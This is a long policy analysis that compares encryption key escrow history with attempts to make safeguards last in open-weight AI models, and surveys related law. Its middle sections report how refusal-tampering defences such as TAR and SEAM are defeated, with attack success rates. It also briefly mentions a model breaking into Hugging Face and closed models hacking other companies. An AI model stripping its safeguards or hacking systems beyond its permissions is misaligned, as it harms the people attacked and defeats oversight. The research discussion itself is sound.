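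AT&T was the only company to release a full product based on the system, and its main customer was the government. The administration decided to allow exports, but foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys two American agencies held, and no foreign market developed.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound checksum. By the 1990s a programmer could add encryption to a product for almost nothing, but Clipper required a special chip, so buyers would have paid more for a product that protected them less. His argument is convincing because the sales problem didn't depend on the flaw he discovered. The discovery therefore proves less than people sometimes suppose, since a longer checksum would have stopped his attack without solving the sales problem.

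The government spent the rest of the decade on revised schemes called key recovery, some of which let private companies hold the keys. To encourage manufacturers to take part, it made it easier for those who did to export their products. It removed that incentive when it relaxed the export rules in January 2000, and the schemes lapsed.

### What the engineers said in 1997 and 2015

Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Bellovin and Schneier, set out the general objection in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997). They began with officials' request for access to stored files and live communications within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge.

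A company that encrypts its records needs a spare key in case an employee dies or forgets a password. But nobody needs a spare key to an encrypted telephone call, because if the connection fails they can call again. Key recovery for communications would therefore serve only the government, while users would pay for it and bear the risk.

The eleven also warned that the system would have to connect thousands of products, thousands of companies holding keys and thousands of police forces, and keep track of hundreds of billions of session keys. Staff would have to release keys quickly to strangers with legal authority, but never to impostors. Nobody had built anything like it, and the eleven doubted that anyone knew how.

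All of them wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) with four colleagues, after police in several countries had begun to ask for access again. By then good encryption software deleted each session key after use, so that someone who broke into a phone today couldn't read messages intercepted last year. Any system that kept keys for the police would lose this protection. It would also be more complex, and complexity breeds security flaws, especially in a feature that engineers can't test openly because police use it in secret. Whoever held the keys would be a target for hostile intelligence services, and hackers had just stolen the background-check files of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office.

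Their last objection was that if Apple or Google could decrypt messages for the FBI, China and Russia would ask for the same. A company could refuse and lose the market, or agree and help those governments read the messages of dissidents and foreign visitors.

The engineers argued that every known design for built-in access made users less safe, though they didn't prove that safe access is impossible. They asked governments to publish a detailed specification that others could examine. Their clearest evidence came from Greece, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders switched on the interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

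### What law enforcement replied

James Comey, then director of the FBI, told senators in July 2015 that he wasn't sure the people who called the problem of access to encrypted data too hard had really tried to solve it. This was a weak reply to experts who had worked on it for almost twenty years, although it's fair to say that most of them had spent that time explaining why access was dangerous rather than trying to design it.

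William Barr made a better argument for access as US Attorney General in 2019. He said that no security is perfect, and that customers might reasonably accept slightly weaker protection if it let police investigate serious crimes. By his reasoning, an extra half a per cent of security for ordinary messages might not be worth leaving more murders unsolved. The engineers' reports can't refute this, because they cover only the security risks of access and not its benefits to police. But Barr had no evidence that the loss of security would be as small as half a per cent, and a single stolen key store could expose everyone whose keys it held.

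In 2018, two officials of GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, answered the old objection that criminals would avoid any product with built-in access. They expected the details of any scheme to become public but thought that criminals wouldn't simply switch services as a result, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The 40-bit browsers suggest that the officials were right about many people.

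Governments also appeal to precedent. A British government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that "The online world is no different." The engineers object that built-in access, unlike a search of one home, requires first weakening security for everyone.

### Apple and the FBI in 2016

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but didn't know its passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system that would let a computer enter passcode guesses, without delays between them and without erasing the data after ten wrong ones.

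With those protections gone, finding a four-digit passcode would have taken at most about 13 minutes. An iPhone needed about 0.08 seconds to check a guess, and there are 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes.

The FBI described this as help with one phone. Its user was dead, and his employer, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search. Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple refused because it expected police to bring it hundreds more phones once the software existed, and other governments to follow. The court never settled the matter, because the government withdrew its request in late March after an outside company sold the FBI another way in. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI's specialists hadn't explored every option before the government told the court that only Apple could help.

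The outcome fits an argument Blaze made in 2011. Police rarely need a built-in way to decrypt messages, he wrote, because readable copies or keys usually exist on some computer they can get into. However, getting in depends on finding security flaws that the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed, so police can't rely on it for every phone.

In effect, the FBI wanted a copy of Apple's software with the safeguards removed. It had to ask Apple because an iPhone runs only system software digitally signed by Apple. Someone who alters an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's signature, because they choose the software that runs it.

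### The wiretap systems in 2024

Congress had more success with telephone networks than the White House had with Clipper. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires telephone companies to build their networks to allow court-ordered wiretaps. It doesn't require them to decrypt what customers have encrypted themselves. The law has worked for three decades in the sense that police get their wiretaps.

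In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telecom companies, and possibly into the systems those companies used for wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that hackers working for China had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

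The public evidence supports a narrower claim than the one people often draw from this breach, that a way in for the police is a way in for everyone. The hackers appear to have entered through ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and they might have stolen call records and listened to calls even without the 1994 law. But the law had required the companies to maintain systems that were worth attacking once someone was inside, as the engineers had warned in 1997.

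In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. The FBI had complained about this kind of encryption for ten years.

### Britain's order to Apple

Apple keeps the keys to most data people store in iCloud, its online storage service, and can therefore hand the data over when a court requires it. In 2022 it introduced an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that leaves most of the keys only on the user's devices.

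British law lets the government issue a "technical capability notice," a secret order that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the order covered data that iCloud users stored anywhere in the world. Apple soon stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases.

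The 2015 objection about other countries now applied between two allies. President Trump compared Britain's order to something one hears about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order. But six weeks later the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a second order in September, aimed at British users. According to the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a new one in July 2026.

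For almost two years the British government refused to say whether a notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that one did, and held that the government had not shown that admitting this would damage national security. Its contents are still secret. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson says Apple has helped police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so."

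New users in Britain can't turn the setting on. Those who already have it will have to turn it off to keep their accounts, though Apple had set no deadline by 19 November (anoni.net, *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). Apple maintains that it has never built a backdoor and never will, and it seems to have complied by withdrawing the protection instead.

The order has worked better than Clipper did because it is compulsory and applies to a company that can change its service for a whole country at once. But it mainly affects people who rely on the encryption Apple provides. A British criminal can still encrypt files with other software before uploading them, while other British users are more exposed to anyone who breaks into Apple's systems.

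### The EU's scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages. A service can't read these messages in transit, so it would have to search them on the user's phone, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning. No one would hold a spare key, but the phone would contain a feature that searched messages on the authorities' behalf and that the user couldn't refuse.

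The proposal, which critics call Chat Control, has narrowed since then. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the general duty to scan, but a report quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025) argues that the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily." In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary law that lets services choose to scan until April 2028. The law exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

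Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Parliament had refused to discuss detection unless encrypted messages were protected. Negotiators still disagree about scanning unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. The Parliament would allow only searches for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge, as *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) also reports.

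Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning shortly before EU governments were due to vote on their position on 2 December. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still unsettled that day and that the final round of talks was planned for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted apps stay in force until 2028.

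### What a built-in control has to do

A control built into a product works only if users who want to remove it can't. Clipper's designers sealed theirs in tamper-resistant hardware and made the receiving chip reject calls that lacked a valid law enforcement access field, but Blaze defeated it without opening the chip. Refusals in open weights have less protection, because no second device rejects an altered copy. The wiretap law lasted because its controls are in the telephone companies' equipment, where customers can't reach them. Users can't reach the filters around a hosted model either.

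The control also shouldn't endanger honest users. Trained refusals do well by this standard, but some measures that might make them more durable could do worse. For example, if the law required developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies remotely, anyone who stole that ability could also shut down a hospital's copy.

Where people have a choice, the control must also give them a reason to accept it. Apple's default iCloud storage is in practice a key escrow system, and it lets Apple help customers who lose their passwords recover their photographs. Apple can't do this if the customer has turned on Advanced Data Protection. Clipper gave buyers no such help. Coin Center's comparison of refusals to Clipper is least convincing on this point, because many buyers want refusals. A company that puts a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to tell customers how to build a bomb, and would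 choose a model that refuses even if no law required one.

But no benefit of this kind will win over the users who matter most to anyone worried about serious harm.

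## Whether safeguards can be made to stay in open weights

Anyone who downloads a model can change every weight, so any safeguard stored in the weights can be removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make removal too burdensome to be worth doing.

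A longer encryption key can make an attack impractical by sharply increasing the computation it requires. Researchers have been looking for a way to make tampering with a model harder to the same degree.

### Refusals that resist retraining

Even retraining on harmless text can weaken ordinary refusal training, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage the safeguards without meaning to. Some researchers therefore prepare a model for tampering before its release. One published method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining during development and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. Another, SEAM, ties harmful learning to the model's general ability, so that a model retrained on harmful answers should get worse at everything else and become useless to the attacker.

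*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested both methods against attacks that involve no retraining and so need less compute than the attacks the defences were built for. The tests used an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and three standard sets of harmful requests. Before the attacks, the model protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2 per cent of requests. Afterwards it gave them to between 73 and 96 per cent, not far below the 85 to 97 per cent for a model with only ordinary refusals. TAR held up better, but its rate still rose from 5 to 26 per cent on one set and from 4 to 62 per cent on another.

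These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a request counted as answered if any of up to 96 attempts succeeded. But ten well-chosen attempts reached about 85 per cent of the full rate. Kuo and colleagues also designed a defence against these attacks, but it reduced the attacks' success by only 10 to 20 per cent. They think such defences fail because they protect the model's refusals but leave its harmful knowledge in place.

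Other testers have had similar results. Developers of defences often report that a model withstood retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best defences last several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights, usually after a small batch of examples). Bengio and colleagues report that fewer than 100 examples have been enough to reverse "unlearning," which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

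The question is hard to settle partly because researchers test in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) applies one set of attacks to 21 open-weight models, and counts a result only if the altered model has lost no more than a tenth of its usefulness. This condition is sensible because an attacker who wrecks the model gains nothing. But no test suite yet covers every kind of tampering, so a defence that passes may still fail against an attack the tests left out.

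### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material, so that removing its refusals exposes little.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from their list of terms associated with biological threats. It flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The strictest filter discarded everything flagged. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier, which discarded about half of them. This two-stage filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

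The researchers tested what the models had learned with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

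The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas defences added to finished models had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining. Retraining on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid those other defences, made no difference to the filtered models. A company that adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose therefore shouldn't bring the dangerous knowledge back by accident.

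The retraining was small in absolute terms. It used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little extra money. They suspect the real obstacle is finding good training text. The documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and a collection that taught weapon-making would presumably need rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be.

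### Adding resistance during training

A newer experiment, *DETER* (2026), goes further than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, a finer filter that is useful because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

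| Model size (parameters) | Whole documents filtered | Individual tokens filtered | Documents filtered, plus steps in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2.09 million |

The method's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. If the trend continued, the method might be much stronger in models of a useful size, but the largest model tested was tiny by current standards. The method also somewhat reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

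The experiments behind the first column and *Deep Ignorance* measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The first column's 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel, whereas the earlier models resisted 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next token of a medical article, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions. A model may pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts that someone trying to make a weapon would need.

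Increasing an attacker's work twentyfold is equivalent to adding a little over four bits to an encryption key. The attacker also has to retrain a filtered model only once, whereas a thief breaking Netscape's 40-bit keys had to start again with each message. Once someone posts the retrained model, thousands of people can download it. Even a dataset that costs $200,000 is a barrier only until one person or government pays for it and shares the model.

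### What a filter can't keep out

A model can use information it has never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with the question. An additional defence prevented this, but none of the defences they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

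They point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model's help. This is only partly reassuring, because knowing what to look for is part of expertise. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than novices, and they expect models with more knowledge of a subject to search better too. If so, a model without the relevant knowledge would still be less dangerous, even with a search engine, than a model that has it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

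Some developers already filter the training data of models that learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers later retrained Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. The experiment doesn't show how much protection remained, because it isn't known how good the model would have been without the filter.

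Filters for ordinary text have a mixed record too. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one kind of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed their public statements in 2025 and found that no developer gave precise details of what it had removed or how well the filter had worked. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies labelling documents as a critical difficulty, because developers must sort an enormous quantity of text accurately.

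Filtering also seems to work better against harms that depend on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as how to handle a particular virus. It does much less to stop a model from being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, because neither requires special knowledge. In some experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues mention the theory that a model must have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it, and suggest that this may be true of behaviour but not of scientific facts.

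Hacking is the hardest ability to filter out. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary experience with code. A filter strict enough to remove that understanding would probably also remove what makes a model useful to programmers, who are among the most valuable customers. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a conflict between safety and commercial aims, and Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate attack from defence as an open question.

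The open-weight models that caused the most concern in 2026, such as GLM-5.3, did so because of their hacking ability, which filtering does little to limit. Filtering is more promising in biology, where Amodei fears the worst harm and where a few months' delay would help least. A developer who could keep only one subject out of a model would have good reason to choose biology.

### Models that give false answers after tampering

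Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. He trains the model to behave normally as released but to give fluent, confident and wrong answers to dangerous requests once someone has removed its refusals. A typical false answer changes one critical detail of a procedure, such as a quantity or a temperature.

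He does this by simulating the removal of refusals during training and rewarding false answers only in that state. A separate part of the training preserves the released model's refusals and ordinary behaviour. In a harmless demonstration, he taught a model to produce a marker phrase instead of false information. The phrase appeared in 0.55 per cent of answers from the intact model and 99.98 per cent of answers from the tampered one.

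He then tested eight models from five families on chemical and biological requests. Seven passed the criteria he had set in advance. After tampering, 51 to 90 per cent of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail without a layperson knowing why, compared with 2 to 45 per cent for the same models without the defence. Another AI model did most of the judging, which adds some uncertainty.

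A high rate of wrong answers didn't always stop an attacker from getting a right one. An attacker who tried each request 64 times got a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on one model, but for 15 of 24 on another. The defence also weakened when the attacker could draw on another model's answers, which cut the share of flawed answers from 83 to 30 per cent.

This defence still has an advantage over the others. One person can remove refusals for everybody, but each user of the tampered model has to check its answers themselves. Checking a chemical or biological procedure is slow and expensive, and someone who could do it reliably might not need the model.

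The method works only on new models, because an attacker who has a clean copy of the same model can use that instead. So it can't protect Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

It also endangers innocent users of altered copies, such as security researchers who use one that a stranger posted. Russinovich acknowledges that these users may encounter confident falsehoods, and says that developers would have to disclose the feature. Wrong answers can also be unsafe. In his audit, 6.9 per cent of the defended models' answers might have made a procedure more hazardous, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Even without tampering, one defended model, gpt-oss-20b, gave specific wrong answers to ordinary laboratory questions about 5 percentage points more often than before the defence was added.

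### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of these methods gives a developer any control over a model after publication. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require such control for some AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

It would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, and interference with a lawful order to shut a system down. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could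 cost it up to $20 million a day.

A company would have to meet three conditions to come under the law:

1. It operates an AI system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that incorporates one.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

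A company that only publishes weights doesn't meet the second condition, unless a court treats a download as similar to a hosted service. The law could cover a company that publishes a model and also runs it for customers, but the duty would make sense only for the company's own servers. It might also cover a cloud company that earned enough from running somebody else's open-weight model. It exempts people who run a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

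The bill mentions the release of weights only once. It requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that, considering factors that include "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available." The Secretary might use this power to bring publishers of open weights under the law, or might decide that the duty makes no sense for them and exclude them.

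A publisher of open weights could not comply with a requirement for an off switch. A downloaded model runs on its owner's machine and needs no connection to the developer, who usually doesn't know who has it. The weights are numbers that other software reads, so the owner can leave out any switch in that software. A developer could train the model to stop working when it receives a certain signal, but the owner controls what the model receives and can retrain it. If an amendment requiring an off switch applied to models that people could download, the only way to obey would be not to publish them, so it would in practice ban open-weight releases of the largest models.

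The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of hosted models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, cites the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face and the awkward use of export law against Anthropic's models. In an August interview posted by his office (2026), Lieu said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. The bill's definitions are reasonable for hosted models, because the companies that run them can switch them off.

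But the office also promises that the bill will address future incidents in which a deployed model "has insufficient guardrails," and that promise is too broad. Suppose a criminal used a downloaded model with its refusals removed, and ten people died as a result. The developer wouldn't have intended this, so it might well count as an incident under the bill, but no company could stop it, even if the Secretary ordered one to.

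The bill had not passed by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats.

Developers could keep a real off switch if they withheld something needed to run the model. They might keep part of the model on their own servers, or tie it to secure hardware that runs only approved copies, much as an iPhone runs only system software signed by Apple. Casper and colleagues discuss both but don't count either as an open-weight release in the usual sense. The hardware would also be expensive, and smaller developers might be unable to use it. Developers could also encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs they have prepared, but current systems can handle only tens of millions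 of parameters, far fewer than any leading model has.

### Comparison with key escrow

Key escrow and durable refusals both have to keep working when the device's owner tries to defeat them. Clipper's escrow feature failed to do so even inside a sealed chip, so the history of encryption gives little reason to expect that a control stored in an ordinary file will last.

Escrow put honest users at risk, but a removable safeguard generally doesn't. *Fool's Gold* is an exception, since it gives some honest users false answers.

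The main danger of a removable safeguard is that people will rely on it. A developer might publish a model it would otherwise have kept on its servers, or a government might allow the release, because the model refused every dangerous request in testing. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests for tampering, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. They found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. Hadley knew of no major release whose developer had published such a test, but Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained that model for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve.

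People who choose an encryption method trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried for years to break it and failed. By that standard, the defences added to finished models have already failed. Filtering training data has done better, but its best result comes from researchers who tested their own 6.9-billion-parameter models on one subject, using questions chosen to be harmless.

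## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

If developers can't stop people from removing refusals from a published model, a government might ban publishing the altered model or the program that altered it. In the United States, such a ban would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech." Programmers challenged the encryption export rules on those grounds in the 1990s, and people often overstate the results.

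A judge in such a case first asks whether the rule restricts speech at all. If it does, the test depends on what the rule aims at. A rule aimed at what the speech communicates faces strict scrutiny, which few rules pass. It must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way available. A rule aimed at something else, which restricts speech only as a side effect, faces a milder test called intermediate scrutiny. It must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. Most of the argument about code is over which test applies.

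### The encryption cases

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, had asked in 1994 to export the cryptography textbook and a diskette containing the same programs. When the U.S. Department of State (1995) reaffirmed that the diskette was a munition, he sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed, without deciding, that the programs were speech. He still upheld the rule because the government was restricting the diskette for what a computer could do with it, not for the ideas in it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the export controls.

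Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence for both. He sued in February 1995. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that source code is speech, which no court had done before. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. In August 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules and forbade the government to enforce them against anyone who published Bernstein's program, but she suspended that order two weeks later while the government appealed.

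On 6 May 1999 a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The ruling covered only source code, not object code, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs.

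The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it binds nobody. The government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing took place, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that he lost in July 2003, when she held that he had no standing, meaning no sufficient injury of his own to sue over. (Some later accounts say that the government settled with him.)

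Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 officials told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained the controlled software. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh that protection. They didn't rule on the export rules, which had since been relaxed, and told the lower court to consider the new version first.

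The government relaxed the export rules itself, and no court permanently ended them, although people say the courts struck them down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, describes the May 1999 ruling that way in its list of documents from the case, and that was true on the day the panel issued it. The government changed the rules twice while Bernstein's case was pending, each time shortly before judges were due to rule on the old ones. Fear of losing may well have influenced it, but that fear isn't a legal precedent. *Junger* still has legal force, but it binds federal courts in only four states and holds only that source code is speech.

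### The DVD case

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 and encrypted them so that only licensed players could play them. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a DVD and let the user copy the film. He was apparently trying to make DVDs play on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player.

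Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. That November he posted an article about DeCSS on his website with the program attached. He later explained that leaving it out would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Hundreds of other sites posted the program too. Eight studios sued. Corley removed the program when a judge ordered him to, but he kept linking to copies elsewhere and urged others to post more. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan banned him from posting DeCSS and from knowingly linking to it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both bans in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

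DeCSS is the closest precedent for a tool that removes a model's refusals. It was a free program that removed a protection someone else had built into a product, and people could use it without understanding how it worked.

The judges accepted that DeCSS was speech. They reasoned that a recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven, and that a programmer can learn from a program even though running it requires a computer. But they refused to treat the two exactly alike, because a recipe produces nothing until a cook has read it, understood it and decided to follow it, while a person can run a program with one click without understanding any of it. Code therefore both communicates and functions, and a law can target the function.

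The court called code speech but still upheld the ban on DeCSS, because the ban targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt films, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. The judges compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The court therefore applied only intermediate scrutiny. Protecting copyrighted films was a substantial interest, and Corley hadn't suggested a narrower way to stop the program from spreading instantly around the world. The government could have punished people who copied films instead of those who posted the program, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method. Under *Corley*, the Constitution doesn't require the law to punish misuse and leave tools alone, as Coin Center argues it should, though that may be good policy.

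Several arguments that failed for Corley would come up again in a case about altered models. He said that the DVD encryption was too weak to count as a protection, since a teenager had broken it, and Judge Kaplan dismissed this as spurious. Kaplan acknowledged that DeCSS was already widely available but thought an order would still deter others. A court might therefore still uphold a ban despite the two facts that opponents of AI controls stress most, that refusals are easy to remove and that copies are widely available.

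Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy, such as a rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs. He reasoned that once a program for bypassing a protection is released, people will use it, and everyone who receives it can pass on perfect copies, so the harm follows closely enough from the distribution. This is the weakest part of the ruling. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit stressed that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural." A judge who took that requirement seriously would ask what altered models have let people do that they couldn't have done otherwise.

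Kaplan was more careful about links because he worried that website owners would stop linking to anything if they might be liable for whatever was on the other site. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was there, knew it was unlawful to offer it, and linked in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld his order without deciding whether the test had to be that strict. A similar test for altered models would probably protect a journalist who mentions where one is, but not a site that lists them for people to download.

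### The law against circumvention

The law behind the case was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed to carry out an international copyright treaty. It forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Separately, it forbids them to make or supply a tool for doing so, if the tool meets any one of three conditions:

- its maker designed it primarily to bypass such a measure;
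- it has little commercially significant use apart from that;
- its supplier markets it for that purpose.

The Act exempts researchers who look for flaws in encryption to advance knowledge in the field, programmers who reverse-engineer a product solely to make other programs work with it, and schools and libraries that bypass a protection to decide whether to buy a work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt more users, but only from the ban on bypassing, so a person may be allowed to bypass a protection but have no lawful place to get the tool.

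These exemptions didn't keep researchers out of trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who defeated the protection on digital music and was threatened with liability if he presented his findings. It also mentions Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer charged with supplying a circumvention tool. A jury acquitted his employer in 2002, but by then other researchers had seen that publishing could lead to an arrest.

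Courts have continued to uphold the Act since *Corley*. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites several such rulings, including a 2022 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington that rejected a challenge by the cryptographer Matthew Green. The court conceded that the Act may make it harder to express things in code but held that the Act doesn't target expression.

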